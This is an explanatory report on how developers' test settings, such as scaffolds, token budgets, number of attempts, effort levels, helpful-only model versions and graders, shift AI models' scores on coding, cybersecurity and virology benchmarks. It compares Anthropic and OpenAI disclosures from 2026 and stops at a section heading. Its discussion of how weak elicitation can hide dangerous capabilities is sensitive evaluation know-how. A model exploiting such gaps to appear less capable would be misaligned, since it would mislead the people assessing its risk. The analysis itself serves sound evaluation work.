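# How developers' test settings change AI models' scores on the same capability benchmark

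## How a benchmark score is produced and which settings can change it

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. AI developers run their models on benchmarks and publish the share of tasks each model solved, usually in a launch announcement or in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. Many benchmarks are public, so several developers report scores on the same one and readers compare those scores. The comparison is valid only if the developers ran the test in roughly the same way, and often they did not. A public benchmark fixes the tasks and most of the marking, but it leaves developers to decide much of how the test is run, including the software around the model, how long the model may work and how many tries it gets.

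These choices matter most for dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by mounting a major cyberattack or developing a biological weapon. Developers and governments rely on the results to decide which precautions a model needs before release. Many of these tests, particularly in cybersecurity, are agent tests, in which the model issues commands to a computer and reads the output until it finishes the task or reaches a limit.

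### From task text to score

Terminal-Bench is a public benchmark of command-line tasks, such as building a Linux kernel from source code. Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the documentation for an open-source version of the benchmark, lists four parts for each of the 89 tasks: an instruction in ordinary language, a container (a sealed computer environment that starts the same way every time), a test script, and a reference solution.

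A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, software that gives it the instruction, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, includes the agent's loop, tools, prompts and memory handling. A model and its scaffold together form a system, and an agent's score always measures the whole system, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also notes.

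The scaffold first adds instructions to the task text, such as how to format commands or whether to plan before acting. The developer writes or picks this prompt and also sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each next word is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, looked at four popular code libraries for GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and found four different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. These settings made little difference on a test that simple. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with only 198 questions. Epoch AI reports that in agent tests the prompt can matter a great deal, and the choice of scaffold more than any other part of the set-up.

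The model then works through the task in a loop. Terminus 2, one of the scaffolds on the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, gives the model a single terminal. At each turn, the model writes an analysis, a plan and some commands, and the scaffold runs the commands and returns what the terminal printed (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*). In the kernel task, the model might list the source files in one turn, start the compiler in the next, and deal with an error message in a later one. Testers also choose which tools to give the model. Inspect Evals supplies separate tools for shell commands and Python code, and some testers add internet access.

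Long attempts can exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The scaffold may then end the attempt, or condense the earlier history and continue. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, condensed the history for the long cybersecurity runs in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026).

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts, with levels such as "high" and "max". More effort generally raises both the score and the cost of the run. The model may not run at the chosen level. When Epoch AI accessed gpt-oss through an intermediary service, one provider, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the setting correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Runs at the same level can also differ widely in cost. The top two entries on the Terminal-Bench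 leaderboard in mid-2026 both used "xhigh" effort and scored 83.8% and 83.1%, a difference within the margins of error, but one run cost about $550 and the other about $2,060.

An attempt ends when the model signals that the job is done or uses up its budget, the limit on tokens, turns, time or computing resources. (A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) Testers can easily change the budget. For example, the configuration in AISBench's *Harbor Terminal-Bench*, a guide to running the test, has a single number that multiplies the time limits. If the budget is too small, the tester can learn little about the model from a failure. The Terminal-Bench (2026) team found eight tasks in version 2.0 whose resource limits were too tight for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

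In the last step, the grader, here a test script, inspects the container. Grading in Terminal-Bench is all or nothing, so a kernel that compiles but fails one check earns zero. Grading can also vary. Inspect Evals lets the script try again up to three times if the network fails while it installs its components; the original has no such retry. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. One of the 28 had asked for a query in one database language and tested for another. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, scored 12.1% higher on the new version.

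The model itself may also change between tests. In December 2025, Inspect Evals ran three small models in its own scaffold and got scores 4.5 to 8.8 percentage points above those the official leaderboard had recorded with Terminus 2 in October. (A rise from 70% to 76% is 6 percentage points.) The team then ran one of the three, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, in Terminus 2. It scored 13.5%, compared with 7.9% in October and 12.4% in the team's own scaffold. The team concluded that OpenAI had probably updated the model without changing its name. Noise could also have contributed, since each run had only 89 tasks. In either case, the scaffold explains little of the gap between gpt-5-nano's two published scores, though a reader comparing only those scores could easily attribute the gap to it.

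A full statement of settings can be short. For a baseline on Terminal-Bench 2.1, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports the model (qwen3.7-plus) and the scaffold (Claude Code 2.1.211). It also reports the temperature and two related sampling values, a limit of 65,536 tokens per request, thinking switched on, five hours per attempt, and three attempts per task with the results averaged. Another tester could change any of these and still publish the result as a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score.

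### Elicitation

Elicitation is everything testers do after training to get a model to show what it can do on a test. Most of the choices above fall under it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists prompts that encourage strategic thinking, tools such as a command line or the internet, scaffolds, groups of model instances that criticise one another's work, and the practice of generating several answers and keeping the best. AISI worries that a careless test will underestimate a model, because a skilled or malicious user may unlock abilities that the test missed. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

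AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and observes that methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. This makes it hard to compare developers, because a prompt that one company has refined for months on its own model may do nothing for a rival's. AISI's protocol tries to make elicitation more repeatable. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, guard against leaks between tuning and test data, and write up the techniques that did not help. AISI also bases the elicitation effort on the type of attacker being considered, since malicious users differ in technical skill, expertise and the computing power they can afford.

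Testers can also inflate a score by adjusting the prompt on the same tasks that count towards it, because the result may then reflect the adjustment more than the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes, treats this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests, as a starting point, tuning on 70% to 80% of the tasks and reporting results only on the rest. Testers who study ordinary use should also try to elicit the model's typical performance rather than its maximum.

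When testing dangerous capabilities, developers must also choose whether to use a version of the model that refuses harmful requests. They train their public models to refuse, and a refusal counts as a failure even though the model may well have had the ability. Developers therefore keep helpful-only models for testing, which are trained or adjusted not to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies at the leading edge of AI, calls them low-refusal models and lists their use as a good practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Developers can also add a safety filter, a separate classifier that blocks or reroutes a model's requests or answers. The same underlying model can thus appear in versions that would score very differently on a hazardous task. For example, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block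 high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

### One attempt or several

A model's output is partly random, so the same system may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, both averaged over tasks. A benchmark can run each task several times and still report pass@1. Terminal-Bench, for example, asks for five attempts per task on its leaderboard and averages the results, which gives a steadier estimate of pass@1. Under pass@5, a task would count as solved if at least one of the five attempts succeeded.

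The standard estimate comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The tester makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible groups of k attempts without a single success in them.

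If a model succeeds in only one of 16 attempts at a task, the task scores 1/16, or about 6%, at pass@1 and 75% at pass@12, which uses the k value that OpenAI chose for some of its cybersecurity tests. There are 1,820 ways to choose 12 attempts out of 16, and 455 of them, exactly a quarter, leave out the successful one.

| Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
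| 1 | 6% | 75% |
| 2 | 13% | 95% |
| 3 | 19% | 99% |
| 4 | 25% | almost 100% |

Chen and colleagues show that computing 1 − (1 − p)^k from the observed success rate p gives a biased estimate. With one success in 16 attempts and k = 12, the result is 54%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that Chen and colleagues' own formula requires independent attempts, and that the number of attempts, n, should be reasonably large relative to k. Sixteen attempts is few for k = 12, so a single success raises a task's estimate from 0% to 75%. The estimate is right on average but varies widely on any one task.

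More attempts can shrink or widen the gap between two models. Suppose that attempts are independent and that each model's success rate is the same on every task. Models that score 50% and 25% at pass@1 then reach about 100% and 97% at pass@12, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 3. Models that score 25% and 10% reach 97% and 72%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 25. When success rates vary from task to task, the models' ranking can also reverse. A model that always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the others stays at 30%, while a model with a 10% chance on every task rises from 10% to 72%. Readers therefore cannot calculate pass@12 from the pass@1 score alone.

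How reasonable a measure pass@k is depends on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues note that it is equivalent to having an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k answers. Their coding model Codex-S solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when at least one of 100 attempts had to succeed. It solved 44.5% when a simple rule chose one of the 100 without seeing the tests. An attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked has something close to an oracle. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may not learn for weeks which answer was right, if ever. Pass@k therefore suits much of cybersecurity better than it suits biology. AISI staff write in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that such pass rates are the main statistics AISI reports from its tests before a model's release.

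The number of attempts can also change which values of other settings give the highest score. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, since varied attempts help when only one of many has to succeed.

### What a score is for

No single set of settings suits everyone who reads a benchmark, because some readers want to know which model is better, others which system is better, and others how much a model could do at its best.

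To compare models, a tester gives each one the same scaffold, tools, budget and number of attempts. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for this purpose. However, a scaffold can help some models more than others and so change their ranking, an effect called model–scaffold interaction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that marking should always be the same for every model, but that using the same conditions for producing answers matters more for some purposes than for others. A score obtained with a prompt that suits a model badly is weak evidence of what that model could do with a better prompt.

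A company choosing between two coding products will use each model inside the scaffold that comes with it, so the test should use that scaffold too. Terminal-Bench reports results for pairs of agent and model, which suits such a buyer, as long as nobody attributes the pair's score to the model alone.

Measuring the best a model can do requires a well-adapted scaffold, a large budget, several attempts and, for hazardous tasks, no refusals. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats capability as a curve that rises with the computing power an agent may use on a task. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound. When AISI tracks progress across models, it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports. It used 50 million when testing how high cyber capability could go. Even tests of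 a model's best performance need a limit, and the Frontier Model Forum proposes matching the effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically manage.

### Why developers may want a high score or a low one

High scores help sell models. Anthropic's launch page for Fable 5 advertised the highest score of any model on a finance benchmark. On a dangerous-capability test, a low score can be more useful to the developer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may argue that a model poses acceptable risk because it scores consistently below an earlier model that they judged safe, or because it lacks a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck to serious harm. Anthropic reported such a finding in its safety results for Opus 5, where the helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run an influence operation autonomously.

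Which settings to check depends on the claim. A sceptical reader of a high coding score would check for a specially tuned scaffold or a score that counts only the best of many attempts. If a cybersecurity score is reassuringly low, the reader would check for a tight budget, a single attempt, a basic scaffold, or a model that refused tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

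A score is also better evidence that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. If a model solves a hazardous task without cheating or having seen the answer, it has the capability, even if the scaffold helped. If it fails, it may lack the capability, or the testers may not have found how to elicit it. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have repeatedly elicited hidden capabilities from models, sometimes long after release. The strength of a low score as evidence therefore depends on how hard the testers tried, and a developer has less commercial reason to try hard on a test it would rather see its model fail.

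None of this shows that developers rig their tests. Anthropic made the stricter choice when it used a helpful-only model for the influence test, and the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to separate the staff who assess models from those who build them. In cybersecurity, the two incentives can also apply to the same score. A high score alarms regulators and may oblige the developer to add safeguards, but it also appeals to defenders who want to find vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers do.

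## What developers' own reports say about their settings

Developers publish their test settings in system cards, which usually give each test a few paragraphs, and in the footnotes of launch pages. Neither has a standard format. To learn how a score was produced, a reader may have to combine a general rule from the front of a document with the section on that test, and sometimes with an older card.

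The general rules differ between companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, by default reports capability scores as the average of five trials at maximum reasoning effort with default sampling settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch page published on 3 September, reports each model's highest score at any effort level. OpenAI adds that it ran its own models in its research environment or through its API, the interface that outside programmers use. ChatGPT may respond slightly differently because its prompts and tools differ.

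OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with the latest versions of earlier models, so the earlier models' scores may not match those OpenAI published when it launched them. OpenAI also treats most of GPT-5.5's safety results as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model run with more parallel computation. It tested Pro separately only where it judged that the extra computation could materially change the risk.

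### Settings on tests that both companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results on Terminal-Bench, on CyberGym and on virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In CyberGym, a model is given a general description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to reproduce the flaw. The table shows how the companies ran some of these tests in 2026. "Not stated" means the developer's description of the test omits the setting, and "unconfirmed" means the setting's value is not established.

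| Test and model | Scaffold | Tools | Budget | Attempts | Prompt | Reasoning effort | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Mythos 5 (June) | not stated | not stated | not stated | 1 per task | describes the flaw; wording not stated | not stated | safeguards off, via API |
| CyberGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber (June) | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | limited release for vetted defenders |
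| SecureBio virology test, Mythos 5.1 (September) | not stated | not stated | not stated | averaged over trials; number not stated | not stated | adjustable; level not stated | final or earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Mythos Preview (April) | Terminus 2 | one terminal | 1 million tokens per task; standard time limits | 5 per task | unconfirmed | maximum | Mythos Preview |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 (September) | Claude Code, "bare" mode | not stated | context up to 1 million tokens; otherwise not stated | 15 per task | not stated | maximum | general release, final snapshot |
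| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra (September) | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | best result at any level | research environment or API |

Only one of the six rows has a token budget for each task. That row comes from notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. According to the notes' page on *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, each task was guaranteed the benchmark's specified hardware resources and could use up to three times as much before the system stopped it. The page also describes the comparison between Mythos Preview's 82% and GPT-5.4's 75.1% as inexact, because OpenAI used a specialised scaffold for GPT-5.4.

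Terminal-Bench itself changed quickly. Anthropic reported scores on version 2.0 in April, using Terminus 2 as the scaffold, and on version 4.0 in September, using Claude Code. In between, a comparison in R&D World (2026) listed version 2.1 scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 83.4% for GPT-5.5 "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own coding scaffold. Mythos 5.1 then scored 60.9% on version 4.0, but the tasks had changed, so the drop from 88.0% doesn't show a decline in capability. Fable 5's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 in June is also hard to interpret, because at least one of the two models, GPT-5.5, ran in its maker's own scaffold.

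How much a developer discloses can vary widely within one document. In the September card, Anthropic describes a test of models' ability to analyse and design RNA sequences. Each model had two hours of tool use, one million tokens, a graphics processor and standard scientific software, and made eight attempts. Human participants had been told to spend no more than two to three hours. Anthropic counts a model's performance as notable if it beats the 75th percentile of those participants, so readers need the time limits to judge the result. Anthropic's June account of CyberGym omits the same information, which readers would need to compare two companies' models on that test.

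Some of the missing information may be in older cards. Anthropic refers readers to them for details of its virology tests, which is reasonable as long as the test stays the same. By September it had changed. Anthropic had updated the SecureBio virology test so that newer models could use thinking and effort settings, and it published scores from both implementations:

| Model | Earlier implementation | Updated implementation |
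|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The two models swapped places between implementations, although the developer, the models and the benchmark were the same. Anthropic does not regard the shifts as meaningful differences in dangerous capability. That is a fair reading for the risk decision, because human experts averaged 0.221 on the test and both models scored far above that in either implementation. But which model appears better at virology depends on the implementation.

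Small shifts matter more for scores near a threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of two longer virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Anthropic took several scores in this group of tests from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals would otherwise have lowered them. The choice of snapshot made little difference to Anthropic's conclusion that the model might have crossed the relevant risk threshold, because the model scored 0.87 on the other task and Anthropic considered the whole set of tests. But it could determine a company's decision if that decision rested on a single score of 0.81.

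OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has its own section on multimodal virology troubleshooting. Although the two companies' questions come from the same supplier, their scores are interchangeable only if the companies also used the same selection of questions, the same marking rule and comparable effort settings. Anthropic's revision shows that implementation alone can move a score by 3 or 4 points.

### Cybersecurity tests that only look alike

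Both companies have tested models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four competitions, and OpenAI used a different collection. A model's score on one is weak evidence of how it would have done on the other, even with identical settings.

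According to *Cybench*, another page of the notes on Anthropic's system cards, the company ran 35 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure limits. It scored them by pass@1 and gave the model a "think" tool for writing out its reasoning between actions. Opus 4.5 scored 0.89, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.96 and Opus 4.6 scored 1.00, each with 30 trials per challenge. Anthropic cut this to 10 trials for Mythos Preview, which also scored 1.00.

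The cut made the estimate less precise but didn't bias it, and it still left 350 attempts. The five missing challenges could matter more. A model that solved all 35 challenges but failed the other five would score 87.5% on the full benchmark. The two scores could therefore differ by as much as 12.5 percentage points, though nothing suggests that the five are that hard. By June, Anthropic had stopped running Cybench because it was largely saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the test to measure further progress.

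For GPT-5.5's capture-the-flag test, OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, a much more generous measure than the single-attempt success rate. Assuming for simplicity that a model has the same chance on every challenge, one that succeeds on 16% of single attempts would score about 88% at pass@12. Opus 4.5 had almost the same score on Cybench, 0.89, but that was its success rate on single attempts.

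OpenAI took a stricter approach on CVE-Bench, a benchmark built from publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in web applications. It reported pass@1 over three attempts and gave GPT-5.5 neither a description of the flaw nor the source code, so the model had to find a weakness from outside before exploiting it. CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw and asks it to reproduce it, which leaves much less searching to do. Anthropic could therefore report a high CyberGym score and OpenAI a lower CVE-Bench score even if their models were equally capable.

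OpenAI's capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench scores are also hard to compare with each other, because part of the difference between them comes from the scoring rule. A reader who sees both percentages under cybersecurity in the same card could easily attribute the whole difference to how hard the tasks are.

### The CyberGym lead of June 2026

CyberGym offers a better comparison because in June 2026 both companies had scores on nominally the same test. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for vetted security professionals, had set a record of 85.6%, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* listed these scores in a table with Mythos 5 at 83.8%. Anthropic's system card gives the same figure for Mythos 5, so the figure probably came from there and not from a new run by OpenAI.

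The lead over Mythos 5 is 1.8 percentage points, or about 27 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks (about 1,290 solved versus 1,263).

Suppose that both companies ran every task once. Anthropic did so for Mythos 5. Each score then has some uncertainty from chance alone, and if the outcomes are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.856 × 0.144 + 0.838 × 0.162) / 1,507] ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 points. The lead is 1.4 times its standard error. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 points in favour of Mythos 5 to 4.4 points in favour of GPT-5.5-Cyber. On this evidence GPT-5.5-Cyber is more likely to be ahead than behind under the conditions tested, but a lead of this size could well arise by chance between two equally good systems.

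Assuming independence probably makes the lead look a little weaker than it is, because both models faced the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other. The standard error of the lead depends on how many tasks only one of the models solved. Independence implies about 390 such tasks. If the true number were 200, the standard error would fall to about 0.9 points, and the lead would be nearly twice its standard error. The companies could settle the number by publishing which tasks each model solved.

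By the same calculation, GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead of 3.8 points over GPT-5.5 is 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mythos 5's lead of 2.0 points over GPT-5.5 is only 1.5 times its standard error. Anthropic described two closer scores on the same test, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview, as "comparable".

Chance is only part of the uncertainty, because the calculation assumes that the companies ran the test the same way. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*, OpenAI called 85.6% the highest "single-model" score it had measured. That wording rules out a team of different models, but the single model may have had several attempts at each task. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 had one attempt per task and ran with safeguards off, but does not name the scaffold, the budget or the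 effort level.

A modest difference in any of these could account for the 27-task gap. Mythos 5 failed to reproduce the target flaw in about 16% of tasks, yet it crashed the program in 99.4% of all tasks. So in nearly all of its failures, about 235 tasks, it crashed the program through a flaw other than the target. In many of these, the model may have stopped too early or mistaken one bug for another, and a larger budget or a prompt to check its work might have helped it succeed in some. It would have needed to succeed in about one in nine to match GPT-5.5-Cyber. It is unknown whether a larger budget would have been enough, and GPT-5.5-Cyber might have gained as much from the same change.

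The Decoder reports that the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mostly meant to reduce unnecessary refusals in security work. Some of the 3.8-point gap between it and GPT-5.5 could therefore reflect fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

The 1.8-point lead is therefore a weak reason for a company to choose one product over the other. Which model scored higher also hardly matters to a government deciding how cautious to be, because both reproduced more than four in five known flaws.

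### The launches of September 2026

Less than three months later, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within two days of each other. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra included scores for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The two companies' documents report many of the same benchmarks, often for the same models, so readers can compare their settings directly.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI listed Astra at 57.9% and Fable 5.1 at 55.8%, a lead of 2.1 points. The Fable 5.1 score comes from Anthropic's card and is an average over 990 runs, with 15 attempts at each of 66 tasks. Anthropic puts the standard error at 1.6 to 2 points for each of its models. If Astra's score is about as precise, the standard error of the difference is between 2.3 and 2.8 points, which is larger than the lead.

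OpenAI's rule of reporting the best effort level biases its scores slightly upward, because the highest of several scores tends to be partly due to luck. If five levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high on average. Real effort levels are rarely equal, so the bias in Astra's score is probably smaller. Anthropic avoided this problem on the same test by fixing the effort at maximum in advance. It did not avoid it elsewhere in the same card, on FrontierCode, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. Fable 5.1's headline score of 63.6% there comes from medium effort, the level at which it did best.

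The result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 also depends on which version of Anthropic's model is compared. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable but with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%, three points above Astra. OpenAI used the Fable score here, but for two other benchmarks it used Mythos scores under the Fable name and said so in a footnote. The Fable score is fairer for most customers because they cannot get Mythos, while the Mythos score is more useful for comparing the underlying models.

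The two documents often give different scores for the same Claude model on the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Claude model | Score in Anthropic's card | Score on OpenAI's page | GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% | 63.4% |
| HealthBench Professional | Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
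| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% | 57.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% | 64.6% |

Noise between separate trials can explain the differences on the two Terminal-Bench tests. OpenAI's figures match the public leaderboard, while Anthropic ran its own trials in the same scaffold, Claude Code, and considers the gaps to be within the noise. Fable 5's two scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 give a measure of that noise. They differ by 2.5 points with the same scaffold, which is more than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1.

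OpenAI and Anthropic ran different versions of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen. OpenAI used the benchmark's official settings on a subset of tasks that work without internet access, while Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading. Opus 5 beats Astra by 2.8 points using Anthropic's figure and loses by 2.4 points using OpenAI's. OpenAI's comparison is sounder here because both of its scores are for the same tasks, and OpenAI notes in a footnote that Anthropic's numbers came from a modified version.

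HealthBench Professional tests how well models help clinicians, and its scores seem to depend more on how answers are graded than on how the models are run. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, using its own GPT-5.4 as the grader and deducting points for length because longer answers tend to score higher. The version of this adjustment in the GPT-5.5 card deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. It lowered GPT-5.5's own score from 57.2% to 51.8%, so OpenAI did not design it to spare its own models. OpenAI also had Opus 5 answer whenever Fable 5.1 refused. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 5.3 points in OpenAI's figures and by 1.3 in Anthropic's. Which lead is more accurate depends on how heavily one thinks long answers should be penalised and on whether a grader made by one of the competitors is neutral.

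OpenAI and Anthropic used different prompts on FrontierCode, whose graders fail a solution that changes files outside the scope of the task, even if the change is helpful. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction, similar to part of the one in its Codex product, to avoid unrelated clean-up and unnecessary files and to follow the project's conventions. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 lost marks for small unrequested edits and that an instruction to be brief reduced them, but it reported scores without changing the official test. With these settings, Astra scored 64.5% on the extended set of tasks and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%.

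OpenAI says that it did not optimise the prompt for the benchmark. Codex users get the same instruction anyway, so including it is defensible when measuring the product. But the row is not an even comparison of models, because only one of them was given advice about something the graders deduct marks for. The 0.9-point lead is small enough that the prompt could explain all of it. Fable 5, the older Anthropic model, scored 64.9% without such advice.

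The largest difference in set-up was on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI listed Astra at 99.9%, Opus 5 at 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol, its own previous model, at 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own scaffold with two settings changed to better match real-world use, and the changes do not specifically target this benchmark. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, called the row misleading, quoting an estimate that Sol would score about 30% in the same scaffold. If that estimate is right, the scaffold accounts for about 22 of the 92 points between the two OpenAI models, and Astra still leads by about 70. The row also makes Sol look much weaker than Opus 5, though Sol might roughly match Opus 5's listed score if it ran in the new scaffold. The table doesn't show how Opus 5 would do in that scaffold.

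Some of Astra's leads are too large for most of these objections to explain. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra scored 64.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points on that test, so the 12-point lead is about twice the standard error of the difference. OpenAI's page does not name the scaffold for this test either, but a difference in scaffolds would have to account for 12 points to explain the whole lead.

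Both companies have since replaced these models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) again uses the two names for one underlying model with different safeguards, so readers of the newer scores still need to check which one a table refers to.

### What disclosure can show about motive

The documents rarely support the conclusion that a developer chose a favourable setting, or left a setting out of its report, to get a particular result. Developers could equally have made most of the choices above to save money, since long runs are expensive, or out of habit, since teams reuse the set-up from their last model.

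Anthropic seems fairly clearly to have cut its Cybench trials from 30 to 10 to save computing time, or at least for some reason other than bias, since the change saves two thirds of that time without changing the expected score. Bias does not easily explain OpenAI's cybersecurity settings for GPT-5.5 either. In the same card, OpenAI used pass@12, which makes success look more likely, and withheld the source code on CVE-Bench, which makes success harder. A company trying to make its model look safe, or to advertise its hacking ability, would be unlikely to choose both. OpenAI may simply have kept the settings it had used before.

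Testing errors can also look like bias. In its June card, Anthropic disclosed a bug in a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. The score depends on the test machine's processor, and earlier runs had used whichever type was available. When Anthropic repeated the test on a single processor type, the results for eight earlier models changed by between -0.5% and +59%, and Sonnet 4.6 moved ahead of Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from 42-fold to 61-fold, and the newer Mythos 5 reached 70-fold. Comparing Mythos 5's new result with Mythos Preview's old one would have shown a 64% improvement, but on equal hardware it was 14%.

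Anthropic uses this test to judge whether its models are close to automating AI research, so scores that were too low were also reassuring. Anthropic found the bug itself, repeated the runs and published a correction that made most of its models look more capable. If an outsider had found the bug first, they might have suspected that the company preferred the low scores. The episode suggests that a developer may leave a setting out of its report because it doesn't know the setting matters.

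OpenAI's September launch page included rows in which Astra lost. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a broad test of expert knowledge, Astra scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI also disclosed the changed scaffold, the extra prompt and, on one security benchmark, the removal of a time limit for its own models. These changes could be expected only to raise Astra's scores or leave them unchanged, and none applied to the Claude scores in the same rows. A company trying to win would produce this pattern, but so would engineers who know their own model well, take competitors' scores from published sources and have no convenient way to rerun them.

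Cost is the easiest of these explanations to check. If a developer published what each run cost, readers could see whether a small budget saved a meaningful amount of money. If it saved only a few hundred dollars on a major risk assessment, cost would be hard to accept as the reason. Readers could also see whether the developer spent more on tests where a high score helps sales than on tests where a high score would oblige it to add safeguards.

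Earlier documents can show whether a developer was already using a setting. If the setting was in use before a model existed, the developer cannot have picked it because it raised that model's score, although the company may have had a reason to favor it from the start. Changes are more informative, such as a new metric, a different subset of tasks or a longer time limit. Developers can make such changes credible by scoring old and new models under both the old and new settings, as Anthropic did with the virology test, or by publishing the settings before they run the model.

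To establish bias, readers would need to know what the developer tried and did not report. The best evidence would be a complete, dated log of runs, including abandoned prompts and scaffolds. Suppose a company tried six scaffolds on a commercial benchmark and published the best result, but ran a test for hazardous capabilities once, with the default scaffold. Readers could see this in the log but not in the final score and its footnote. Such logs would be most valuable for the tests on which a company bases its safety decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) at least makes those tests easy to find, because it separates the tests that inform its risk classifications from "additional informational assessments".

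Outsiders without access to logs could record, for each setting a developer changed, whether the change moved the score in the direction that suited the company, which is up on a benchmark used to sell the model and down on a test of dangerous capabilities. If chance alone decided the direction, nine or more changes out of ten would suit the company only about 1% of the time. The count would have to include changes that worked against the company, such as the length penalty on HealthBench. A lopsided count would still not prove intent, because a team can favour its own model without noticing, but readers would know which way to correct that company's scores.

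## Experiments that change the scaffold, the tools or the prompt

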